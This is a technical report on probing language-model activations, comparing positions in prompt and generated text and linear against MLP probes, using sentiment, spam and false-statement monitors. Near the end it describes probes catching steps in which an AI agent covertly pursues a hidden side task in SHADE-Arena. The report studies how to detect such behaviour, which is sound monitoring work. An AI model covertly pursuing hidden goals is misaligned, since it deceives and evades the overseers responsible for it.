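*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026) also supports combining generated tokens. It compared language models' activations with reference embeddings from other sources, in tasks involving images, reasoning and proteins. It measured alignment, which is how similarly the two sets of vectors arrange the same items. Averaging over the generated tokens gave better alignment than using any single token or the prompt tokens. Averaging over prompt tokens did not bring the same benefit.

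Generated tokens can be informative even though Khatri's probes lost accuracy as they moved into the generated text. His labels describe the input, and free continuation did not require the models to keep the review's sentiment available. In the work of Dong and colleagues and in *Reasoning Theater*, the labels describe later text, and each generated token brings the model closer to it. The ICML paper measures alignment instead of accuracy on a label, and its best results come from averaging many tokens, whereas Khatri read one at a time. A label can become harder to read at generated token 20 and still be easy to recover from all 20 tokens together, or from the prompt.

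### Labels that describe the generated text

A monitor that looks for false claims or harmful advice has to probe activations on the text that the model generates. Apart from small numerical differences, these activations are the same whether the model picked the tokens or a researcher pasted them in. A researcher can therefore generate and label the responses first, then run each prompt and response together through the model in one parallel pass and save every activation. The formatting has to be exactly the same as during generation.

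The training texts should still come from the model being monitored, because text by people or other models differs in style, length and the kinds of mistakes it contains. For example, if a researcher inserts false statements that the model would never have produced, a probe may learn to detect text the model assigns low probability, and then miss false statements the model is likely to produce.

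Tillman and Mossing built their dataset of factual answers by sampling five answers to each question from the same version of GPT-4o that they probed. They used an answer key to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and kept only questions whose five answers were all correct or all incorrect. No question appeared in both the training and test sets.

Because of that filter, every answer to a given question has the same label, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the model can answer the question correctly, without using what it wrote. The label would then describe the response but might be just as easy to predict from the question alone. Keeping questions with both correct and incorrect answers would require the probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

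The choice of tokens to average can also change a monitor's verdict. Suppose a response of 200 tokens contains a false claim of ten tokens, and a linear probe scores each of those ten at 3 and every other token at −0.2, with positive scores meaning "false". The average over the whole response is

(10 × 3 − 190 × 0.2) / 200 = −0.04

so the probe misses the claim. Averaged over a stretch of 50 tokens that includes the claim, the score is (10 × 3 − 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.44, and the probe catches it. A monitor that looks for short episodes should therefore average over short windows or use attention pooling. The work that Tillman and Mossing cite on factual errors also points to specific tokens, since it found the clearest signs of truthfulness at the words that state the exact answer.

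Another candidate is the marker that ends the model's turn. Gilg and colleagues placed true and false statements in the model's or the user's turn and applied their preference probe at the end-of-turn marker. They had trained the probe only on preferences between tasks, but its scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. Because the researchers inserted the statements themselves, a monitor would still need testing on claims that the model makes unprompted.

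The table lists starting points for each kind of label. Validation data from the intended use should decide between them.

| What the label describes | Example | Position to try first | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, with the evidence spread through it or summed up at the end | Sentiment of a short review | Last content token | Template tokens, mean pooling |
| The input, with the evidence in a few words | Emotion, a harmful phrase in a long prompt | Attention pooling over the input | Max pooling of sparse autoencoder features |
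| The input, with few labelled examples | A new moderation category | Last token after an added question | The model's own yes-or-no answer |
| The model's evaluation of the input | How much it prefers a task | End-of-turn marker or role name | Final prompt token |
| The coming response | Length, success, final answer | Final prompt token | Attention pooling over the prompt and the tokens generated so far |
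| The text generated so far | A false claim | Attention pooling or short windows over generated tokens | The tokens that state the claim, the marker that ends the model's turn |

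## Why accuracy falls as the probed token moves away from the input

Khatri reports that accuracy falls as the probed token gets further from the input, but he does not establish the cause. His design and data do rule out two explanations.

One is a mismatch between training and test positions, since each position had its own probe.

The evidence counts against the other possible explanation, numerical noise. Rounding differences between two runs can change which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which it continues with different text. But accuracy also fell on texts for which both runs had picked the same tokens. At every position, average accuracy on these texts differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point from the average on texts whose continuations diverged.

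Four explanations remain, and more than one could be true.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A later token's activation serves the next prediction, which often doesn't depend on the label | Accuracy stays high if the model needs the label to continue |
| Attention copies less from the prompt as the continuation grows | Accuracy falls even if the same text follows every input |
| Variation from the current token and the new text swamps the label | Accuracy recovers if the same text follows every input |
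| The continuation drifts to another topic or sentiment | Errors concentrate where the continuation's sentiment differs from the review's |

### Why the label does not have to fade

Under greedy decoding, the input determines every later activation. Write X for the review, Y for its label and h(t) for the activation at generated token t. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing the review reduces uncertainty about the label. Because h(t) is a function of X, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

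I(Y; h(t)) ≤ I(Y; X)

No later activation can hold more information about the label than the review does.

The same theorem would force a steady decline if the model computed each activation from the previous one alone:

X → h(prompt) → h(5) → h(10) → h(20)

But generated token 20 attends directly to every word of the review through the cache, so its activation can contain information that the last prompt token's activation lacks. Accuracy could in principle rise again.

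The mutual information between the activation and the label may not fall when probe accuracy does. One of Llama's activations has 4,096 numbers, far more than it takes to tell 10,662 reviews apart. If no two reviews produce exactly the same vector, someone with unlimited computing power could work out which review a vector came from and look up its label. A probe's falling accuracy measures how much harder the label has become to extract.

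Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits this case. Let V be the set of predictors someone is able to use, such as all logistic regressions. Then

H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average of −log p(correct label) that any predictor in V can reach using h

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average it can reach without seeing h

usable information = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

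H_V(Y | h) is an average of the cross-entropy that probe training minimizes, so a probe's loss on test texts estimates it. With balanced labels and base-2 logarithms, H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example, the label depends on whether two entries have the same sign. If each entry is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, the activation holds 1 bit of information about the label. A linear probe can use none of it, while an MLP could recover the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

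Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original, though a reader can use almost none of it until it is decrypted. Likewise, a property of the input could be easier to read from a language model's later activations than from its earlier ones.

The input doesn't always become harder to read from activations as the model generates text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described by a caption, then compared its activations with embeddings of the matching image. Alignment with the image embeddings was 0.410 for activations averaged over the generated tokens, compared with 0.184 for the prompt tokens. The model wasn't given the image, so the generated tokens had no extra information about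 it. Alignment also rose as the text moved from a generic preamble to the particular scene.

On spam, the MLPs lose less accuracy than logistic regression, which suggests that some of the label information becomes nonlinear. But on sentiment, they lose at least as much as logistic regression in every model, so nonlinear encoding can't be the main explanation there unless it is too complex for the MLPs to learn from the available data.

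### How much separation is lost

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the fall. Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution for each class, with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the averages, the accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. We can invert this to find the d that corresponds to each accuracy of logistic regression on Llama's activations.

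| Position | Sentiment accuracy (%) | d | Share of the prompt's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 87.4 | 2.29 | 100% |
| Generated token 5 | 83.5 | 1.95 | 85% |
| Generated token 10 | 79.2 | 1.63 | 71% |
| Generated token 20 | 75.4 | 1.37 | 60% |

These figures are only illustrative, because each accuracy is an average over four layers and real scores need not be normally distributed. The result is similar without block 3. Accuracy in the deeper blocks, averaged over all three models, falls from about 90% at the prompt to 81–83% over the three generated positions, so d falls to roughly 70% of its value at the prompt.

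Accuracy alone can't identify the cause, because in this model different changes can reduce the separation d by the same amount. d is the gap between the two classes divided by the spread within each class. It falls to 60% of its earlier value if the gap shrinks by 40%, as it might if attention copied less from the review, or if the gap stays the same and the spread grows by two thirds, as it might if the new text added variation. A researcher with the saved activations could measure the gap and the spread separately along the probe's direction.

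A linear probe ignores variation at right angles to its own direction. The new text can therefore lower the probe's accuracy only by adding variation along the direction that separates the labels, or by making that direction harder to find from 8,530 training sentences. If the direction is harder to find, a larger training set should improve accuracy more at token 20 than at the prompt.

### What the next token needs

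The next token is much easier to read from an activation than later tokens are. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J-6B, an older model with 28 blocks. They selected places in ordinary text where the model had predicted the next token correctly, then trained linear maps to recover its predictions from a single activation. The best map recovered the next token in 98.0% of cases, but the three tokens after that in only 29.2%, 19.0% and 15.8%.

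Pal and colleagues recovered more with a stronger method. They placed the activation in a separate run of the model, after a prompt trained to bring out the activation's contents, and recovered the same three later tokens 48.4%, 43.7% and 46.9% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this method also received the tokens in between. Still, the result fits the idea that an activation can hold information that a linear readout misses.

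A model might store information that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. Under the paper's alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to help with later ones.

To compare the two, they trained "myopic" models. In ordinary training, an error at a later token also changes what the model learns to compute at earlier tokens. Myopic training removes that part of the training signal, so the model has no incentive to prepare for later tokens. On a synthetic task designed to require preparation, the myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero, while ordinary models were almost perfect.

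On natural text, the difference was much smaller. A model with GPT-2's architecture had a cross-entropy of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it could matter more in Khatri's models, which have 4 to 8 billion.

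*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation in a more recent model, Gemma 2. Its linear maps, trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, relied less on pre-cached features than on features used directly for the current prediction.

If this holds for Khatri's models, a probe should find a review's sentiment easily at generated token 20 mainly when the sentiment helps predict token 21. If the continuation has moved on to the film's running time, the sentiment is of little use at that point. It can stay in the cached keys and values of earlier tokens, where the model can retrieve it if it becomes relevant again.

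Studies in which the model needs the probed property find little or no decline in accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had models reason about a situation before giving a judgement, and probed for attributes such as intention and obligation. Average balanced accuracy fell 2.7 points, from 73.8% at the last input token to 71.1% after the reasoning, when the model was about to output its judgement. On Qwen3-8B, three attributes were easier to decode at the later position. The labels and setup differ too much from Khatri's to compare the numbers directly.

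In a second example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) probed models for the type of the innermost bracket still open. The model needs this information to predict which closing bracket can come next. Accuracy was close to 100% along the sequence and 97.1% at its end. Unlike an input label such as sentiment, this property changes as brackets open and close, but the result still shows that activations late in a sequence aren't inherently harder to probe.

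The task also seems to affect how far ahead a model computes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on text generated from a formal grammar, the model's computation before each output related mostly to the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, this computation contained a relatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead.

### Sentiment stored at punctuation

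*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that models summarize sentiment at punctuation marks and use those summaries when processing later tokens.

The test used film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B, an open model, had classified correctly when prompted. Removing the sentiment direction from the activations at every token and layer reduced accuracy by 38 points, from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. Removing random directions everywhere had almost no effect.

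Khatri therefore often compares a full stop, where sentiment information tends to collect, with whatever token comes fifth, tenth or twentieth in the continuation. This could explain why the sentiment probes lose accuracy fastest per token right after the prompt. If so, probes should do better on generated full stops and commas than on other generated tokens at the same distance. Khatri doesn't break his results down by probed token, so this remains untested.

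Tigges and colleagues also varied the distance, using short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends with a sentence about how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers added irrelevant text after each statement of preference and compared the effect of altering the full stop with that of altering the phrase before it.

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of the full stop relative to the phrase |
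|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The further away the statement was, the more the model relied on the full stop. A distance of 22 tokens, slightly beyond Khatri's last position, doesn't by itself stop a model from using stored sentiment. However, the ratios don't show whether the model retrieved less in total.

### Attention and filler tokens

Generated tokens take up some of the attention that would otherwise go to the prompt. If the prompt were a 25-token review and a head spread its attention evenly, the review would receive 100% of the weight at the last prompt token and 25/45, or 56%, at the 20th generated token. Real heads are selective, so the actual share could be much higher or lower.

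The share of attention on the prompt is also a poor measure of how much information reaches a later token. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied filler tokens, meaningless tokens such as dots placed between a question and its answer. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answered some questions better with filler. Attention from DeepSeek V3's answer position to the question peaked at 15.8% without filler and fell to 3–4% at the same layer with filler, even though the model got more answers right. The filler tokens attended to the question and the answer position attended to the filler tokens, so information still arrived indirectly.

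The dots held specific content. In questions about the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to decode in the first few dots and the second in later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum could be decoded just before the answer. In a related task that added a given number to a retrieved fact, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cached keys and values of 100 dots with those from another question. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

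This is good evidence that a model can carry information through many tokens of meaningless text. It may not apply to Khatri's setup, since these models are far larger and their prompts included a task and worked examples containing filler. A decline in accuracy could also be misread in the atomic number example, because a probe trained to find only the first number would become less accurate along the row of dots even while the model was successfully computing the sum.

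### Variation and drift in the generated text

Many reviews have a full stop as their last prompt token, but generated token 20 can be almost anything. The current token has a large effect on activations in early layers. In Khatri's data, when two runs on the same text were processing different tokens, their activations after block 3 typically differed by about the length of the vector, while numerical noise changed them by only about 0.3%.

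The current token's influence can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. That influence should be strongest in early layers, but block 3 loses about the same share of its margin over the baseline as the deeper blocks do. The meaning of the new text would have to interfere as well.

Models may also represent sentiment differently in different contexts. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. A linear probe at token 20 has to find one direction that works for a wide mix of tokens and sentences, which would be harder if the best direction varied with context.

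Khatri's diverging runs provide a rough test of how much the continuation affects the probe's prediction. When the same input received two different continuations, the prediction at token 20 differed between the runs 12.9% of the time. The label was also the same in both runs, and predictions almost never changed when the tokens matched, so the different continuations must have caused nearly all of the changes.

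Accuracy on texts with matching continuations is 6.9 points lower at token 20 than at the prompt. If the prompt errors persist and the additional errors depend entirely on the words the model generates, two unrelated continuations would rarely share the additional errors. The probe's verdicts on the two would then differ for roughly 2 × 6.9 = 13.8% of texts. The observed rate is close to this, so the particular continuation probably accounts for much of the additional error. But this doesn't show that the text adds more variation than before, because a weaker label signal would also make the verdict easier for the text to change.

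The continuation might also express a different sentiment from the input. After "a clumsy thriller that somehow works", a model given no instruction could generate a complaint about the ending or start a negative review of another film. The activation at token 20 might then represent the new sentiment well, while the label still describes the original sentence.

It wouldn't take much drift to produce the whole fall in Llama. Suppose the probe reads the sentiment of the new text as accurately as it reads the review at the prompt, and a fraction m of continuations have the opposite sentiment. Then

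0.874 × (1 − m) + 0.126 × m = 0.754

which gives m = 0.16. If about one continuation in six reversed the sentiment, accuracy would fall from 87.4% to 75.4% without the model representing sentiment any less clearly. Many continuations are probably neutral instead, which would leave the probe to rely on whatever remained of the original sentiment.

Drift may affect spam less. The continuation of a message about a prize draw is likely to read like an advertisement too, so the generated words could also indicate the label. That would be consistent with the MLP probes' small drops in accuracy, but Khatri doesn't describe the continuations.

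### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would add the same 20 tokens to every review, such as a sentence about where the film was showing. The researcher could run each review and its added text through the model in one parallel pass, then train a new probe on the last added token. Using identical added text would remove drift and most of the variation. If accuracy returned to about 87%, differences in the generated text would be the main cause of the drop. If it stayed near 75%, the later activations would contain less information about the label, or contain it in a less accessible form.

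A second fixed continuation could then test whether the label's relevance to the next word matters. It would be as long as the sentence about the cinema but end with "Overall, the film was", so that the next word depends on the sentiment. If the label were much easier to decode after this continuation, distance would be a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy, and the label's usefulness for predicting the next word would be a good one. Several versions of each continuation would be necessary, since the wording of any one sentence might affect the result.

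Adding neutral tokens after the review, such as 5, 10, 20 or 100 dots, would vary the distance with almost no new content. A steady fall in accuracy would suggest that attention copies less from the review as the distance grows. This interpretation needs caution, because results on filler tokens suggest that a model might use the dots for computation. Asking about the sentiment before the review would show whether the dots carry more information when the prompt has already set a task.

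Researchers could also use Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing to test whether the model can still retrieve the label, by adding a question about the original review after generated token 20. Because a question can raise accuracy by itself, the right comparison is with the same question asked immediately after the review. Equal accuracy would mean the model could still retrieve the sentiment but hadn't represented it clearly at token 20. Lower accuracy after the continuation would mean the new text interferes with retrieval, perhaps because the model confuses the review's sentiment with the continuation's.

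A researcher could find out where the remaining 75% accuracy comes from by blocking attention from the generated tokens to the review while keeping the generated text fixed. New probes trained on these runs could use only what the continuation reveals about the label. If they were still about 75% accurate, the original probes at token 20 might have relied only on the generated text. If they fell to 50%, the label information must have come through attention to the review. The first token of the prompt should stay visible, because many attention heads place spare attention there and blocking it could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses word counts from the continuation could also test how much the text reveals about the label, without using activations.

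To test for drift directly, people who had not seen the original review could label each continuation as positive, negative or neutral. If drift caused the fall, the probe's errors would be concentrated where the continuation's label differed from the review's, and a new probe trained on the continuation labels would do better at token 20. Khatri did not save the full continuations, so the test would require generating them again. That should be easy in fp32, where changing the batch size did not alter any of the generated tokens he checked.

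## Choosing between a linear probe and an MLP probe

The better probe differs between Khatri's two tasks. The table shows MLP-1's accuracy minus logistic regression's, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean the MLP is more accurate.

| Task | Model | Prompt | Token 5 | Token 10 | Token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
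| Sentiment | Qwen3-8B | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Spam | Gemma-3-4B | +1.6 | +1.8 | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| Spam | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.9 | +4.3 | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| Spam | Qwen3-8B | +1.6 | +1.9 | +4.5 | +5.5 |

On sentiment, logistic regression beats both MLPs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and position. The exception is Gemma at the prompt, where MLP-3 leads by 0.1 points. Logistic regression's largest lead is 2.7 points, over MLP-3 on Qwen at token 5. On spam, both MLPs beat logistic regression in every combination, by 0.9 to 1.7 points at the prompt and 5.1 to 6.0 points at token 20.

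The spam gap looks larger in error rate than in accuracy. On Llama at token 20, logistic regression misclassifies 8.9% of the 804 test messages (about 72) and MLP-1 misclassifies 2.9% (about 23). Relative to the majority-class baseline of 86.6%, skill is 0.34 for logistic regression and 0.78 for MLP-1. Even if the two probes never got the same message wrong, the paired standard error would be only 1.2 points, so the choice of test messages can't explain a 6-point gap.

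The sentiment gaps are much less certain. On Llama at token 20, logistic regression leads by 1.8 points, or 19 sentences. If the two probes disagreed on 200 sentences, that lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. Khatri also trained each probe with only one seed. It is safer to say that the MLPs gained nothing on sentiment than that they did worse.

The two extra hidden layers in MLP-3 don't help consistently. MLP-3 scores higher than MLP-1 in 10 of the 24 cells and lower in 13. On spam at tokens 10 and 20, it scores lower for all three models.

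### Parameters and overfitting

For an activation with 4,096 entries, logistic regression with one output learns 4,096 weights and a bias. MLP-1 learns 256 × 4,096 weights and 256 biases in its hidden layer, plus 256 weights and a bias for its output. MLP-3 adds two hidden layers, each with 256 × 256 weights and 256 biases. Khatri had 8,530 training sentences for sentiment and roughly 3,600 training messages for spam.

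| Probe | Parameters | Per training sentence (sentiment) | Per training message (spam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| MLP-1 | 1,049,089 | 123 | about 290 |
| MLP-3 | 1,180,673 | 138 | about 330 |

With over a hundred parameters per example, an MLP can fit its training labels by memorizing individual texts. The usual sign of this overfitting is that training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise. Early stopping ends training at about that point. The weights start small and have little time to grow, so the probe behaves like a much simpler one than its parameter count suggests. This is probably why an MLP with a million parameters can reach 99% on spam after training on only 3,600 messages.

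An MLP can copy any linear probe exactly with two hidden units, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. If logistic regression beats an MLP by more than chance, the cause must therefore be how the MLP was trained. The MLPs' slightly lower accuracy on sentiment points to overfitting or imperfect optimization and isn't evidence about how the models represent sentiment.

Logistic regression can overfit too. On spam, it has more weights than there are training messages, so a direction that separates those messages perfectly almost certainly exists, even at token 20. We need to explain why the direction that training finds works less well on new messages.

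### Why the MLPs win on spam

Khatri doesn't investigate the cause of the spam gap or break it down by layer. His averages include block 3, so the gap could be concentrated there. At the prompt it could come entirely from block 3, since a lead of 3.6 points there and none at the other three blocks would average 0.9 points.

At token 20, MLP-1's average lead over logistic regression is very unlikely to come from block 3 alone. On Llama, its leads at the four blocks add up to 4 × 6.0 = 24 points. At block 3, MLP-1 can't score above 100%, and logistic regression should do no worse than the majority rule's 86.6%, so that block can account for at most 13.4 points. That leaves at least 10.6 points for the three deeper blocks, an average lead of at least 3.5 points per block.

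One possible explanation is that there are several kinds of spam, such as prize draws, ringtones and chat lines, each with its own direction in the activations. A linear probe can still detect them by adding the directions together, but this also adds up their noise.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds. Each raises the activation by s along its own direction, and every message has independent noise with standard deviation σ along all four. A linear probe that sums the four directions, with its threshold halfway between spam and ordinary messages, has an error rate of

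Φ( −s / (2σ√4) ) = Φ( −s / 4σ )

An MLP can apply a threshold to each direction before adding them, which removes most of the noise from the other three.

| Signal relative to noise, s/σ | Linear probe's error rate | MLP's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 6 | 6.7% | 0.1% of spam, 0.5% of ordinary messages |

In this example, increasing the noise by two thirds turns a negligible gap into a large one, much like the change between the prompt and token 20. Each kind of spam still has a single direction, so a growing gap doesn't prove that the models have started to encode spam less linearly. The example also fits the sentiment results. If sentiment lies mostly along one direction, as Tigges and colleagues found, an MLP has no separate signals to threshold.

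The encoding itself may also become less linear at later tokens. To test which explanation is right, one could sort the spam by kind, train a linear probe for each kind, and flag a message when any of the probes fires. If the combined probes were as accurate as MLP-1, the mixture of kinds would explain the gap. If a linear probe for a single kind were still less accurate than an MLP trained on the same kind, a nonlinear encoding would be more likely.

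Class imbalance is a weaker explanation. If the training set has the usual share of spam, only about 480 of its messages are spam. But both probe types train on the same messages with the same loss, so imbalance would have to hurt logistic regression more, perhaps by leaving its threshold in the wrong place. AUROC would reveal this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Khatri also computed macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, but doesn't report the values. Cutting the sentiment training set to 3,600 sentences, 13.4% of them positive, would test the explanation more directly. If the MLPs then took the lead on sentiment, the makeup of the training set would be the likely cause.

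Poor tuning of logistic regression is harder to rule out. Logistic regression had only early stopping, while the MLPs also had dropout. The lack of an L2 penalty should matter more on spam, where the probe has more weights than examples, and at token 20, where there is probably more noise to fit.

The learning rate can matter as well. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried four learning rates for a linear probe that detects false statements by a language model:

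| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.620 | 0.499 | 0.442 | 0.339 |

Khatri used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. His probes may not have had the same problem, because he standardized the activations. This makes their entries much larger than those in *Telling FIBS*, so a probe's score changes faster at the same learning rate. Still, a linear probe's result can depend heavily on the learning rate, and he didn't vary it.

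The easiest checks need only the saved activations. Khatri, or anyone else who has them, could report the spam gap at each block, then refit logistic regression with a range of L2 penalties and several seeds. If a tuned linear probe matched MLP-1, the other explanations would be unnecessary.

### How powerful should a probe be?

A powerful probe may compute the label itself instead of reading it from the activation. For example, if an activation encoded two digits that the model had to add, but not their sum, an MLP probe with enough training examples could learn to add them. Its high accuracy would then wrongly suggest that the model had already added them. Selectivity tests can detect memorization, but they don't rule out this kind of computation.

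*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate of how much information about a label an activation contains. This makes sense for that purpose, but the estimate may include information that the model itself cannot use.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the probe computed the value that the probe outputs. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and probed the activation at the equals sign for each digit of the answer. In the models that read each number as a single token and had to output the whole answer as one token, an MLP probe decoded the units digit much better than a linear probe did.

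Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the models may store this digit nonlinearly. They also point out that the models got the digit right only 85.7% of the time, which would limit any probe's accuracy. Another possibility is that the MLP probe computed the digit itself from information about the two numbers being added.

Another of their results is some evidence that the MLP probes weren't doing the addition themselves. Models that output one digit at a time didn't need to compute the later digits by the equals sign, and linear probes for those digits stayed near chance there. MLP probes showed the same overall pattern. However, the activations of these models may have held less information about the two numbers.

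A probe can also be too weak. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, using probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while the best MLPs got fewer than 2% wrong, so the model seemed to store the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes became highly accurate.

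Whose turn it is determines how the ownership labels map to the color labels. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is White. A linear probe can't compute this, just as it couldn't compute the label that depended on whether two entries had the same sign. The MLP probe could succeed by combining ownership with whose turn it was.

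Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite this case as evidence. The linear probe missed information that the model had, but the MLP probably computed the colour from two simpler facts. When an MLP probe is much more accurate than a linear probe, it is worth checking whether a linear probe could predict the label if it were defined differently.

### Linear, MLP and random-forest probes

The advantage of an MLP over a linear probe depends on the property being probed, even within one model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models, which together cover six languages, for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used a linear probe, an MLP with 64 hidden units and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

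| Property | Linear | MLP | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About 0.9–1.0 at every layer | About the same | 0.65–0.90, falling with depth |
| Lemma | 0.8–1.0 in the first layers, then falling | Higher, with a smaller fall | Not tested |

The linear probe's accuracy on lemmas fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, and Turkish also gained the most from the MLP. Li and Subramani conclude that the models encode word identity less and less linearly in later layers, while inflection stays linear throughout. They compared layers, so their results don't show that the encoding of spam also becomes less linear across token positions.

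On lemmas, the linear probe has more parameters than the MLP, so extra parameters can't explain the MLP's lead. With 4,096 inputs and, say, 3,000 lemmas, the linear probe would have 12.3 million weights and the MLP only about 454,000. However, part of the gap may come from the training objective, since the linear probe minimized squared error and the MLP minimized cross-entropy.

The type of nonlinearity matters as well as the amount. The random forest is also nonlinear, but it did worse than the linear probe on inflection. A decision tree typically splits on one entry of the activation at a time, which works badly when the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of entries.

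### More capacity or more input

Letting a probe read more tokens and layers can also improve it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared this with adding capacity. They trained four probes on about 153,000 conversations to detect statements that a model believes to be false. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 4,096-entry activations.

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters | Validation AUROC |
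|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token at one layer | 4,097 | 0.925 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | One token at one layer | 1,049,089 | 0.956 |
| EFC | The last user and assistant turns at six layers | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | The last user and assistant turns at six layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

EFC (early-fusion covariance) compresses each token's six activations into short vectors, then uses their average and how their entries vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

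Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe closed about two fifths of its gap to a perfect AUROC, and EFC closed nearly all of it. Size doesn't explain EFC's advantage, because six MLPs, one per layer, would have 6.3 million parameters in total, about twice as many as EFC.

The comparison still somewhat exaggerates the benefit of using more tokens and layers. The linear probe and MLP scores are each the average score of six single-layer probes. In later tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of the six probes, which probably works better than a typical single layer. EFC and the axial probe are also nonlinear, so testing a linear probe on the same tokens and layers would show how much of the gain comes from the extra input alone.

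The four probes' AUROCs were much closer on new data from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent with access to software tools sometimes pursues a hidden side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question after each of the agent's steps and probed the answer. On most of the larger models, the AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the AUROC was 0.98 for EFC and the axial probe, 0.94 for the MLP and 0.89 for the linear probe.

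With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless steps, either EFC or the axial probe caught the most side-task steps of the four probes on seven of the nine models. The MLP probe did best on one, and the linear probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra, one of the three largest models. Reading more of the text is therefore a better first upgrade than adding a hidden layer, though it doesn't always help.

Tuning can also change which type of probe scores higher. With settings chosen on Qwen3.5-397B, the single-layer MLPs had an average validation AUROC of 0.917 on Kimi K3, below the linear probes' 0.923. With the best settings for Kimi K3, the MLPs reached 0.946.

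### When to add a hidden layer

These results support starting with logistic regression and making an MLP earn its place:

1. Tune logistic regression at the chosen layer and position. Try a range of L2 penalties on validation texts and make sure that training has converged.
2. If it isn't accurate enough, try reading more tokens or layers, and consider whether another definition of the label would suit a linear probe better.
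3. Train MLP-1 on the same texts. Tune it as carefully as logistic regression and use several seeds.
4. Compare the two on held-out texts with a paired test, then repeat the comparison on texts from a different source.
5. Keep the MLP only if its lead holds up on both.

Comparing the probes on texts from a different source is especially important for spam, because an MLP could outperform a linear probe by learning the differences between British marketing and Singaporean chat in more detail. If so, its lead should shrink when the spam and ordinary messages come from the same country.

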